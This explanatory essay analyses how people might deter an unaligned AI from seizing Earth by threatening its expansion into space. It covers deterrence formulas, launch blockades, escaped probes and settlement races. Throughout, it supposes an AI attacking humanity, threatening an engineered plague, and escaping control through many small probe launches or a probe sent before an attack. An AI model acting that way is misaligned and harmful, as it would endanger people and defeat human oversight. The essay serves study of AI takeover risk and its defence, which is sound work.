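# Threatening an unaligned AI's prospects of expansion into space

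## Why space could be what an unaligned AI has most to lose

An unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and humanity at large do not share. If one grew strong enough to fight people for control of the Earth, people would want to deter it by making an attack worth less to it than peace. One speculative way to do this is to threaten its future in space. Almost all the energy and matter that anyone could ever use lies beyond the solar system, so for an AI that wants as much of both as possible, nearly everything it values is still out there, unclaimed and undefended. People and aligned AIs (systems that act for the people they serve) might threaten to compete for those resources, stop the AI from leaving, or ruin what it would gain.

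Nobody has tried any of this, and no experiment bears on it directly. The distances and quantities come from cosmology and are fairly firm. The reasoning about threats comes from game theory and holds only to the extent that its assumptions about what each side wants are correct. People can only make informed judgements about what an advanced AI would want, and those judgements differ a good deal.

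### How people with most of the resources could still lose

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes. That hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources and aligned AI can copy it and gain a similar amount of influence. For example, if the unaligned AI grows rich by running companies, an aligned AI can run companies too and pay the profits to people.

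The figure of 99% comes from a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action and receives a share. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The theorem also requires the game to be symmetric, so that if two players swap actions, they swap shares. Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition against the last one, and each member picks actions with the same odds as the outsider, independently of everyone else. All 100 players then have the same expected share, which must be 1% because the shares add up to 1, so the coalition's expected share is 99%.

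This guarantees a large majority only a share in proportion to its size, and a smaller majority may not be able to secure even that. A reader of Taylor's post pointed to symmetric games in which a coalition of just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half. The proof also requires the majority to know what the minority is doing well enough to copy it. Taylor noted that in the real world a good plan depends on one's position, so it is unclear what it would mean to copy a plan from a different position. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, added that people may fail to understand a subtle strategy. Christiano thinks the assumption is false as stated but close enough to the truth to be worth reasoning from, while watching for ways it could fail.

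The fixed total is the part of the theorem that matters for threats. Players in a unit-sum game cannot destroy any of the total, so they cannot threaten to. Christiano gave the example of a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The majority cannot copy this threat, because destroying the world would put 99 times as much at risk for the majority as for the minority.

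Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* makes the same point with a small game. Player B gets 3 if B wins and nothing otherwise. Player A gets 3 for winning, 2 if B wins, and nothing if both lose. A moves first and holds a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. A can press it, surrender, or pass it to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, despite moving first and having the same options as B, because A would much rather see B win than have both lose, while B is indifferent between A winning and both losing.

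Christiano listed human fragility among the ways that strategy-stealing could fail. An AI that cares only about paperclips (the stock example of an arbitrary goal) could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people live on, and people could make no equivalent threat against paperclips. But he added in a parenthesis that the asymmetry "may also go the other way", because values implemented in machines depend on a lot of complex infrastructure, which may turn out to be more or less of a liability than people's dependence on ecosystems.

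Christiano was thinking of infrastructure, presumably on Earth. Space is a far larger candidate for the same reversal, and another item on his list suggests why. People care about many things besides the long-run future. If an AI spends all its resources on influencing that future while people spend a tenth of theirs, Christiano observed, the AI might end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. That single-mindedness helps the AI compete, but it also leaves the AI with no other source of value if the long-run future goes badly for it. An AI of this kind that lost the distant galaxies would lose almost everything it cares about, while a person would lose very little that people ordinarily care about.

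### How large the prize is, and how slowly it shrinks

Physics limits how much of the universe anyone starting from Earth could use. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated this limit from the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of space is speeding up. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years, but none beyond that. Ord estimates that this region, called the reachable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An earlier survey paper, *A Map of the Universe*, estimated that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is within his range.

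Ord also gives the power of the light available at each scale. Dividing each figure by the largest shows that very little of the total is available near Earth.

| Scale | Power of the available light | Fraction of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth (the sunlight that falls on it) | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ watts | 10⁻²⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ watts | 10⁻⁹ |
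| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts | 1 |

Humanity today runs on about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the first row.

The bottom row is an upper limit, and a real civilisation would probably fall well short of it. Probes (uncrewed craft that travel to another star or galaxy and build industry there) would fly slower than light, and the volume within reach falls with the cube of the speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, only a thousandth of the matter is reachable, which is still some 20 million galaxies. Below about 0.2% of the speed of light, a craft starting from here may not escape the Milky Way. About 98% of the matter in the reachable universe is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that gathering it may be hopeless. Counting only starlight, though, underestimates the energy that stars contain. They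 radiate less than 0.1% of their mass over their lifetimes, while matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. Even after these corrections, the solar system is a tiny share of the total. For an AI that could never leave the Milky Way, the Sun would still supply only about one part in 100 billion of the available power.

The cosmology could also be wrong. Ord's limits assume a particular account of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Present measurements agree with that account to within about 10% but do not exclude the alternatives. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies. If it grew stronger, space might tear apart all structures at a definite time, and anyone with plans for the far future could not wait as long to act on them.

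The reachable universe shrinks every year, but so slowly that an AI could wait a long time and lose little of it. About three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable, or about one part in 5 billion. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the reachable universe, and it takes about 50 million years to lose 1%. The loss becomes serious, at about 20%, only when the delay approaches a billion years. These proportions hold for craft at any speed from 2% of light speed upward. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, had already concluded that the relative loss is what matters and that it gives humanity no reason for a desperate rush. Christiano made the same point in passing, noting that astronomical events unfold over millions of millennia, while human decisions move the start of colonisation by decades.

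The same arithmetic applies to an AI whose satisfaction is proportional to the resources it eventually controls and which does not care when it gets them. Waiting a century would lose it one part in 50 million of those resources, so giving up 1% of them to a rival would be as bad as waiting 50 million years. If spending a century consolidating its position on Earth improved its chance of getting everything by even one in a million, it would expect to gain many times what it lost by waiting. Stars would also keep burning during the delay, but Ord thinks this loss is insignificant for anyone who can tap a reasonable fraction of the mass itself.

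So a threat only to delay such an AI's expansion into space by a few decades or centuries would carry little weight, as long as nobody else used that time to expand. If people launched probes during a century in which the AI was held back, it would lose a share of the resources in space, which would matter to it far more than the delay itself.

### Contest, denial and despoliation

People could cut an AI's share of resources in space in three ways. They could compete for resources that neither side yet holds (contest), stop the AI from leaving or arriving (denial), or destroy or use up resources so that whoever wins gets less (despoliation).

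The three differ in how much the side making the threat would lose by carrying it out. In a contest, people keep whatever they take, so they have a clear motive to follow through. Apart from whatever is wasted on racing, a contest also resembles a unit-sum game, in which the majority's resources should give it an advantage. But people might want those galaxies anyway, and if they intend to take everything they can regardless of how the AI behaves, the AI gains nothing by behaving well. For the threat to work, people must be willing to leave the AI some part of space uncontested if it behaves well.

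Denial keeps the resources intact for people to use later, but it has to last. A blockade that ends after a thousand years deprives a patient AI of only one part in 5 million of what it could have had. Despoliation violates the unit-sum condition because it makes the total smaller. It resembles the minority's threat to destroy the world, with the roles reversed. People might not carry out a threat when doing so gains them nothing, and any estimate of whether the threat works should account for that.

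### The condition for deterrence

Take an AI whose satisfaction is proportional to the resources it ends up with, and let R be everything within reach. If it keeps the peace, it gets a share s, worth sR. If it attacks, it wins with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose that when it wins, there is a probability k that the threat against it takes effect, and that the threat then removes a fraction d of its winnings. On average the AI keeps a fraction 1 − kd of what it wins, so attacking is worth q(1 − kd)R. The AI attacks if

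q(1 − kd) > s.

R appears on both sides and cancels. Rearranged, the threat deters if kd is greater than 1 − s/q.

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning and would get 10% of the resources in peace. Then kd must be greater than 1 − 0.1/0.6, or about 0.83. A threat that is certain to take effect must remove more than five sixths of what the AI wins, and one that would remove everything must be more than 83% likely to take effect. A threat that is 90% likely to take effect and would destroy 90% of what the AI wins would not be enough, because 0.9 × 0.9 is only 0.81. The table gives the required kd for some other values, which are illustrative because nobody knows what q or s would be.

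| AI's share in peace (s) | 30% chance of winning | 60% chance of winning | 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 30% | no threat needed | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% | no threat needed | 0.17 | 0.44 |

An AI that can expect only a 1% share in peace is almost impossible to deter once it has a real chance of victory, because people would have to threaten nearly everything it could win, with near certainty. Raising its share to 30% does more to deter it than any plausible improvement in the threat. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, covers the special case with no threat, in which people would have to offer more than half of the universe to an AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Adding a threat with a kd of 0.5 reduces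 the necessary offer to just over a quarter. Such a threat therefore makes more sense as a way to reduce the share people must offer than as a substitute for offering one.

The condition also connects with Christiano's example. If each side's chance of taking everything in a war matched its share of the resources, an AI with 1% of the resources would win 1% of the time. It could also expect 1% in peace, so it would have no reason to fight and people would have no need to threaten it. Threats become useful when the AI's chance of victory exceeds its peaceful share, and human fragility would tend to create that gap.

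The terms k and s are easy to overestimate. The probability k applies only to cases where the AI has already won, when people are least able to do anything. It is the probability that probes, weapons or aligned AIs survive the defeat of the people who made the threat and then carry it out. A fleet that people can launch only while they control Earth adds nothing to k. The share s is what the AI believes it would get in peace. If the AI suspects that the systems behind the threat might be triggered by accident, or that people will take its share once they are stronger, s falls and an attack looks better. A more alarming threat can raise kd and lower s at the same time.

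Perhaps the least expected result is that R cancels. For an AI with proportional goals, a prize of 20 billion galaxies increases both the temptation to defy people and the force of their threat to withhold the prize. These effects offset each other exactly because the same galaxies are at stake in both. Doubling the number of galaxies would therefore make the AI neither easier nor harder to restrain.

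The size of the threatened loss does determine which threats matter. Suppose people threaten to destroy every factory and data centre in the solar system, but the AI expects its probes to have left by then. It would lose only about 10⁻²⁰ of the prize, so d is effectively zero. Attacks on the AI's assets on Earth can still reduce q by helping people win the war, but they would be a negligible punishment for an AI that won. A threat that is meant to work even if people lose has to target the resources in space, because nothing else is large enough to matter to this AI.

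### What the AI would have to want

All of this assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much to the AI, however much it already has, and that it doesn't mind waiting for them. An AI with other goals would value space differently, and different threats would work on it.

An AI that could reach its goals with a small share of space would be hard to deter by threatening its expansion, but there would also be little need to. If the output of a few stars, say, were enough, ruining half the galaxies, or even 99% of them, would not deprive it of anything it values. People would have to give up very little for peace. If they can credibly promise it those few stars, attacking would gain it nothing more and could fail.

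Forethought proposes to produce something like this deliberately, by training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In its main example, an AI's satisfaction from wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which is already close to its maximum at a few hundred dollars. Suppose this AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. A promise of less than $400 is then enough to keep it peaceful. For an AI 10,000 times less averse to risk, the price is about $3.94 million, which is still tiny compared with the value of a galaxy. The result depends on the two probabilities and hardly at all on how much of the universe would survive the war. Forethought acknowledges that an AI almost certain of victory would still rebel, because no promise could be more reliable than its chance of winning.

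Many people doubt that an advanced AI's goals would be so easy to satisfy. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "probably not". An AI is likely to have many goals, and if even one of them can never be fully satisfied, the AI will want all the remaining resources. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could use more resources to become surer that the car is red and to defend it in case distant aliens arrive in a million years. A goal that can be fully satisfied may still require vast resources, such as a whole galaxy.

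The argument is persuasive that an AI would take more of the universe if it could do so without risk, but weaker on how much it would risk to get more. Suppose that 99% of an AI's satisfaction comes from goals that a small share fulfils, and that the remaining 1% is proportional to its share of the universe. If it gets 10% of the universe in peace, peace is worth 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991. Victory without any threat is worth 1, so the AI attacks only if it is more than 99.1% sure of winning. At a 60% chance of winning, no threat is needed to deter it, whereas the purely proportional AI needed a kd of 0.83. At 99.5%, the unlimited goal makes attacking worthwhile unless there is a threat, and a kd of a little over 0.4 deters it, provided that what survives still covers the AI's modest needs. So for AIs with mixed goals, a threat to space matters mainly when they are nearly certain to win, and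 unfortunately those are the AIs against which people would have the most trouble keeping k high.

An AI that strongly discounts the future has less to lose in space. The resources it can reach grow at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light, while the weight it gives to later rewards shrinks exponentially. Further expansion is therefore eventually not worth the effort. Even a very low discount rate is enough to make other galaxies not worth reaching. Getting to half of the reachable ones takes 30 billion years even at the speed of light, and at a discount of one part in a billion per year, a galaxy reached after that long counts for about 10⁻¹³ of its full value.

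Discounting reduces the value of nearby stars much less. Assume that stars are as common everywhere as they are around the Sun, about four for every thousand cubic light years, and that an AI expands at a tenth of the speed of light and discounts at 1% a year. By rough arithmetic, all the stars it could ever reach are worth about as much to it as 100 Suns today. At 10% a year, they are worth about a tenth of one Sun, and almost everything the AI values is in the solar system. The moderately impatient AI, at 1%, is also the one that a temporary blockade would work against. It would lose 63% of what it hoped to gain in space if it were delayed by a hundred years, while a patient AI would lose almost nothing. A threat to ruin distant galaxies would not sway the moderately impatient AI.

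An AI with locust values wants fast expansion and consumption for their own sake, whatever anyone builds afterwards. These values may also make it a formidable competitor in a race. It wants space as much as the proportional AI does, but it loses nothing if someone destroys a region it has already passed through, because it has already had what it wanted there. It loses a great deal if someone burns the resources ahead of it or reaches them first, so threats against it would have to target regions it hasn't yet reached.

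Some goals would give an AI no wish to expand into space, such as leaving nature unspoiled or staying inside the solar system. People could not deter such an AI by threatening to close off space, though one that wanted nature left unspoiled might take a threat to settle the galaxies very seriously.

It is unknown which of these descriptions would fit a real system, and evidence from present models is thin. Forethought reports initial experiments in which language models that learned risk aversion on small gambles mostly, though imperfectly, kept it when the stakes in the question became astronomical. It also cites earlier work in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as cautious. Forethought concedes that gambles over $100,000 are very different from a real opportunity to take over the world.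 A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Risk-Averse AIs* would be surprised if anything like current techniques carried risk aversion over to a superintelligence. The reply was that proponents of the idea are also unsure and claim only that the chances justify the attempt. These experiments measured how models choose between sums of money in a written question. No study has shown that any present system values distant stars or galaxies, or would make any sacrifice to secure them.

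## Stopping an AI from leaving Earth or the solar system

The condition for deterrence rests on the assumption that an AI that attacks and loses gets nothing, which is true only if the AI cannot escape into space. If a single probe got away and could build more probes where it landed, an AI defeated on Earth might still take much of the universe. An AI that won would be even harder to stop from leaving, because it would control the launch sites.

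People would have the best chance of stopping an AI from leaving early on, while it still depends on rockets launched from Earth or on new industry nearby. How long that period would last depends on how competition in space unfolds.

### Three stages of competition

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. On Earth, someone could take control with the most powerful AI or with machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, the competition moves to the solar system, where the goal is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If nobody wins there either, it moves to other stars. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing.

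Stone thinks the first builder of a swarm may win because collectors power mines, which supply material for more collectors. In a 2013 plan to dismantle Mercury for this purpose, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that gathering the material would take 31 years, with 99% of it mined in the last four. Stone calculates that a builder's collecting area would grow about 80-fold in the first four years, so a rival starting four years late would need 80 times the initial investment to catch up, for example $40 billion instead of $500 million.

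Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that falls on Earth. With that much power, the leader could shut others out, for example by building closer to the Sun and shading their collectors. It could also interfere with departures. If a rival used lasers to push a probe toward Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, whoever controlled the solar system could cut the beam before the probe got up to speed. If the probe also needed the lasers to slow down, cutting them later would make it fly past its target.

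Commenters doubted several parts of Stone's argument. One pointed out that the technology for self-copying industry in space would also work on Earth, so every faction that had it would already be growing as fast as it could, and none would wait a year while a rival got started. The same commenter thought Stone's timescale of 20 to 60 years for a full swarm might be much too long, since a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years, ignoring waste heat. Stone accepted that his range was a subjective opinion, but answered that a weaker power might still overtake the leader by investing in space while the others competed on Earth.

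Both may be right, because the advantage a lead gives depends on how fast industry doubles. A one-year lead gives only 15% more industry if doubling takes five years, but about 4,000 times as much if it takes a month. Fast doubling therefore makes even a short lead more dangerous, though it also makes a long lead less likely.

Another commenter suspected that growth on Earth would decide the outcome before space became important. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives this some support, but by its account a country would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the others if they kept trading among themselves. Some also doubted that the work could be kept secret. Nobody has anything like a self-copying asteroid mine, and building one quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. Stone himself gave only about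 a 20% chance that someone could briefly disguise the early work as ordinary mining.

For an unaligned AI, the second stage probably lasts a few years or decades at most, while its space industry is growing quickly but is still small enough to find and destroy.

### Ways to stop a launch

Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) notes that rockets launch from large sites that are very hard to conceal and easy to sabotage. This favours whichever side wants to prevent launches, whether that is people or the AI. A defender could also shoot rockets down as they climb, or attack them from orbit. The paper studies only the method of filling low orbits with debris, but allows that sabotage or interception could prove far more effective.

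Accidental debris would do little to stop an AI from leaving Earth. Even in a runaway cascade of satellite collisions (Kessler syndrome), a rocket bound for deep space would pass through the crowded orbits in minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. Deliberately releasing large amounts of fine debris could do more. If a rocket would suffer E fatal hits on average, it gets through with probability e^(−E). At E = 10, the AI would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of at least one success, and that number grows exponentially with E, so sending more rockets soon becomes hopeless. Shielding works much better. If it stops nine hits in ten, E falls from 10 to 1 and each rocket has a 37% chance of getting through.

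In *Could space debris block access to outer space?*, Forethought concludes that shielding would more likely than not give the escaping rocket the advantage in the end. However, it describes the work as a rough note and is unsure how shields would fare against debris designed to pierce them. The author said in the comments that deliberate debris seemed "much less of a big deal" after the investigation than before it.

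Debris would be a poor threat against a patient AI even if it worked. It would block human rockets as well as the AI's, and such an AI would lose almost nothing from a delay in which nobody expands. Fragments in low orbit also fall back to Earth, the smallest within days, so someone would have to keep replacing them. People would also lose the satellites that warn of missile attacks and check compliance with treaties. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reports that more than 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimetre are already in orbit, and warns that under the wrong circumstances any one of them could damage a country's nuclear command system.

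But if one side already had a self-sufficient base beyond Earth, closing the orbits with debris would trap its rival while the base kept growing. Forethought worries about a state doing this to the rest of the world, and an unaligned AI with a base on the Moon could do the same to people. Debris would deprive the AI of a share of space only if the base belonged to people.

### Settling space first

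An aligned AI could also deny resources to an escaped rival by taking them first. An AI trusted to do research and run industry could build a large base in the solar system from resources that nobody owns. Any unaligned AI that appeared later, even one with equally good technology, would face an opponent with far more energy and materials.

Leaving those resources alone could be dangerous even for people who don't want to use them. If defensive AIs stay on Earth and a hostile one escapes, it might build weapons in space that nothing on Earth could withstand, or steer an asteroid at the planet. Aligned AIs would therefore need at least enough resources to defeat anything a rival could build from what they left unclaimed. However, large structures in space may be fragile, so a cheap projectile from Earth might wreck an enormous laser, at least until the side in space had grown much stronger.

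The more serious difficulty is that aligned AIs do only what people allow. Companies, police forces and armies would probably control most defensive systems, and settling the asteroid belt may be outside their mandates. The growth of an AI more powerful than any government might frighten the public, even if it was supposed to share their values, and an aligned AI would have to take that fear seriously. The law is also unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over celestial bodies, but lawyers disagree about whether it permits mining. According to the Stimson Center, a 2015 US law gives American businesses the right to extract resources in space, and other governments have passed similar laws.

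People also have good reasons to limit their own expansion into space. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that early claims in the solar system could let one country or company turn a temporary technical lead into permanent dominance without using force. It suggests delaying large-scale extraction and restricting claims, perhaps by requiring many countries to approve them. The rules might take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

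A ban on expansion into space conflicts with settling it first, because the ban restrains only the AIs that obey it and leaves the solar system empty for one that doesn't. An exception could allow aligned AIs to expand as soon as a hostile one escapes, but they would start late, and with monthly doubling a year's delay would be disastrous. A better compromise might be a jointly controlled force, in place before any escape, with enough industry to find and destroy banned construction but no right to use the rest of the solar system. No one has shown how large the force would need to be, or that rival governments would trust one another to run it.

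An AI that could industrialise space could probably also build enough defences to protect one country from another's nuclear weapons. Governments might then have to either agree to hold back from expanding into space, with some way to check that everyone did, or expand quickly themselves.

### When some launches get through

A blockade that stops nearly every launch can still fail, because an AI can keep trying. If people stop each launch with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n launches escapes is 1 − pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is about 63% for 100 launches and about 99% for 459.

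| Launches stopped | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the risk of any escape below 1% over 100 attempts, the defence could let through only about one attempt in 10,000. Small probes make this harder, because a probe may need few resources to begin building at its destination, so an AI could spread its resources across many small launches.

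Real attempts would not be independent, which could help or hurt the defenders. If people stop launches by holding every launch site, all the launches are blocked unless the AI captures the sites. A 1% chance of losing the sites then means a 1% chance of an escape, whether the AI plans 100 launches or 10,000. But if people rely on shooting rockets down, the AI can learn from each failure, and the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Preventing attempts is therefore much better than defeating them one at a time.

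If people settled other stars, a hostile AI could also arise in a colony and leave from there. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a guard AI. The guard would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony and would let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. A probe that a hostile AI launched illegally would carry no guard, so the scheme could prevent unguarded launches only from colonies whose founders followed the rule.

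The guards would have to be almost perfect. With guards at a billion stars, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each would again give a 63% chance of at least one failure. Identical guards might all share a bug, but using many designs would make it more likely that at least one was bad. Forethought also warns that the scheme could involve extensive surveillance and lock in bad rules. It would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code.

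### Pursuing or outgrowing an escaped probe

An AI that escapes into space can still be pursued, and it starts with very little industry. Suppose a probe of 100 tonnes reaches the outer solar system while aligned AIs already run 100 million tonnes of industry in space. That is a million times the probe's mass, so the probe would need about 20 doublings to match it. If both sides double at the same rate, the probe never catches up. Even if the pursuers take 15 months to double and the probe's industry takes 12, catching up takes a century. But if people have forbidden their AIs to grow, the probe catches up in 20 years, or in 20 months if it doubles monthly. So the pursuers need permission to expand as much as they need a large initial advantage.

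A probe travelling to Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years away, at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive after 44 years. Pursuers travelling twice as fast would take 22 years, so they would have 22 years to notice the launch, build a faster craft and send it. For a star ten times as far away, they would have 220 years. But they would also need to know where the probe had gone. There are roughly 130 stars within 20 light years of the Sun, and if the pursuers lost track of the probe, they might have to send craft to all of them. They would also have to arrive early enough, and with enough equipment, to stop the probe from establishing itself, because removing an AI that has already settled a star could take far more resources.

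Deterrence depends heavily on whether anyone can catch an escaped probe. Let e be the share of everything within reach that an AI could expect to get by escaping after a defeat on Earth. With q, k and d as before, the AI's expected share from attacking is q(1 − kd) + (1 − q)e. In the earlier example, where the AI had a 60% chance of winning and a 10% share in peace, kd had to exceed 0.83 to deter an attack.

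Now suppose the AI makes 100 launches against a defence that stops 99% of them, and a successful probe would secure 40% of the universe on average. Then e is 0.63 × 0.4, or about 0.25, and defeat alone is worth slightly more than 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of everything to the AI overall. It would attack even if people were certain to destroy all its winnings. If pursuit could hold an escaped probe to 1% of the universe, however, e would be only 0.006 and the required kd would rise from 0.83 to 0.84. The 40% and 1% figures are invented, but the comparison shows that people could tolerate an imperfect blockade if they were good at pursuit.

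### Threatening war on Earth over distant galaxies

If people could neither block a launch nor catch a probe, they might threaten to destroy both themselves and the AI on Earth unless it gave up part of space. Stone considered a version of this with two superpowers, only one of which can reach other stars. He doubted that the weaker power could convincingly threaten mutual destruction to get half the galaxy. Its leaders would be sacrificing their own people for something those people hardly think about, and would probably lose power for suggesting it.

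He is right that a threat of certain war is hard to believe. If the stronger power refused, the weaker one would lose everything and gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A threat to run a small risk of war is more believable. Suppose both populations value everything on Earth at 1 and half the galaxy at 0.01. The weaker power would accept a risk of just under 1% to gain its half, and the stronger power would give up half rather than face a risk of about the same size. Neither has a clear advantage, so a dispute over the galaxy could become dangerous even though neither side would choose a war over it.

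Evidence from nuclear crises doesn't settle who would back down. Political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that countries with weaker nuclear forces are less likely to start a confrontation and more likely to yield if it escalates. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* criticizes how he measures strength. It cites David Logan's point that the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads in 1966 but had loaded barely half of them on missiles and aircraft. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser objected that Kroenig had not overturned the older analysis, in which superiority matters little once each side can destroy the other. All these crises were over things on Earth that both sides cared about.

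People would be in a weaker position against an unaligned AI than Stone's lesser superpower. Suppose the AI cares only about its share of space and has not yet left Earth, so it would lose everything in a war. It would give up half of space only to avoid a risk of war above 50%, while people with the values above would accept a risk of only about 1% to gain half the galaxy. The AI could therefore wait for them to give in. To avoid a 1% risk, it would give up at most 1% of space, though 1% of the reachable universe is still about 200 million galaxies.

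People could more credibly threaten to respond to an attack with mutual destruction if the attack would kill them anyway, because they would have little left to lose. But this threat only works until the AI has a probe out of their reach, so an AI planning an attack has a strong reason to launch a probe first.

People would give up less by carrying out more limited threats. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* suggests that countries allied to the United States could demand the means to destroy American data centres if it cut off their access to advanced AI, and mentions the idea of putting the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a more general form of deterrence, in which countries would threaten to sabotage one another's destabilising AI projects. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence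 Strategy is wrong* argues that this would not produce a stable balance and that uncertainty about who might strike, and when, would make miscalculation more likely.

People could make the same kind of threat against an AI's young industry in space by warning that they will destroy its factories if it launches a probe without permission. They could carry out this threat without destroying themselves, and the AI would lose its best means of sending more probes. The AI would still be tempted to launch as soon as it thought one probe could outrun pursuit, and it would launch sooner if it expected the factories to be destroyed anyway.

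## Racing for unclaimed stars and galaxies

If a hostile AI's probe escapes for good, people can still compete with the AI for unsettled stars and galaxies. They could also threaten to do so before any fighting starts, by warning that they, or the aligned AIs that outlive them, will race an attacker to everything within reach. In a race, the AI would lose whatever the other side reached first, plus whatever resources the racers burned trying to go faster. Estimates of the second loss range from almost nothing to most of the usable resources in space, and the threat works differently at each end of that range.

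### Hanson's model of a settlement race

The case for large waste goes back to *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by economist Robin Hanson. Hanson asked what a region of space would look like long after a wave of alien settlers had passed through, and whether the quiet stars around us could be such a region.

In his model, space is almost empty apart from scattered oases, such as stars. A seed (a small craft that can start a colony) lands at an oasis and grows there for a while, and the colony then uses what it has built to launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. Settlers have different preferences, which they pass on to their descendants. They choose when to launch, how many seeds to send, how far and how fast to send them, and how tough to make them.

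Suppose a colony launches N seeds, one in A survives the flight, and each survivor has probability Q of reaching a target that is still empty. The colony can expect (N/A) × Q daughter colonies. If it waits longer before launching, it has more resources and can launch more seeds, which raises N. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources to build, which lowers N. Longer flights raise A.

The frontier moves more slowly than the seeds because each colony needs time to grow before it launches its own. If a colony grows for 20 years and its seeds then fly 10 light years at half the speed of light, the frontier advances 10 light years every 40 years, or a quarter of the speed of light. Launching after only 10 years would raise this to a third, though with fewer seeds.

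At the very front, every oasis ahead is empty, so Q is 1. If colonies there averaged more than one surviving daughter each, some could launch a little earlier or aim a little further and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until colonies at the front average exactly one surviving daughter each. By then, all growth at the oases goes into replacing the seeds that die between them, and settlers who spent anything on other purposes have fallen behind.

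Much of the spending goes on protecting seeds in flight. Hanson calculated that if every light year carries the same risk and only one ordinary seed in a trillion would survive a flight, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million seeds that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far. Halving the risk per light year doubles how far seeds penetrate, so settlers will spend up to a million times as much per seed to achieve it.

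Random delays make most settlers fall behind the front eventually, into regions where others already hold many of the oases. As congestion grows, each generation stays longer before launching and cares less about being near the front. Settlers also try poorer kinds of oasis and put more resources into finding out which ones are still empty. Each generation is larger than the last and, on average, further behind the front. But these settlers have inherited a strong preference for keeping up, so they ignore or leave any oasis where growth would be too slow.

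Hanson compared the result of a race to colonize space to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks mostly untouched. The colonists at the front would leave behind abandoned colonies, wrecked seeds and a great deal of matter that they could not use quickly enough to be worthwhile. That might explain why astronomers who surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars found no sign that anything was intercepting even 1% of the light.

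He acknowledged that the model omits some possibilities. A second, slower wave of settlers with different preferences might use what the first wave ignored, although a wave moving at less than 79% of the first one's speed would cover less than half its volume. Colonies might also find ways to coordinate or enforce property rights.

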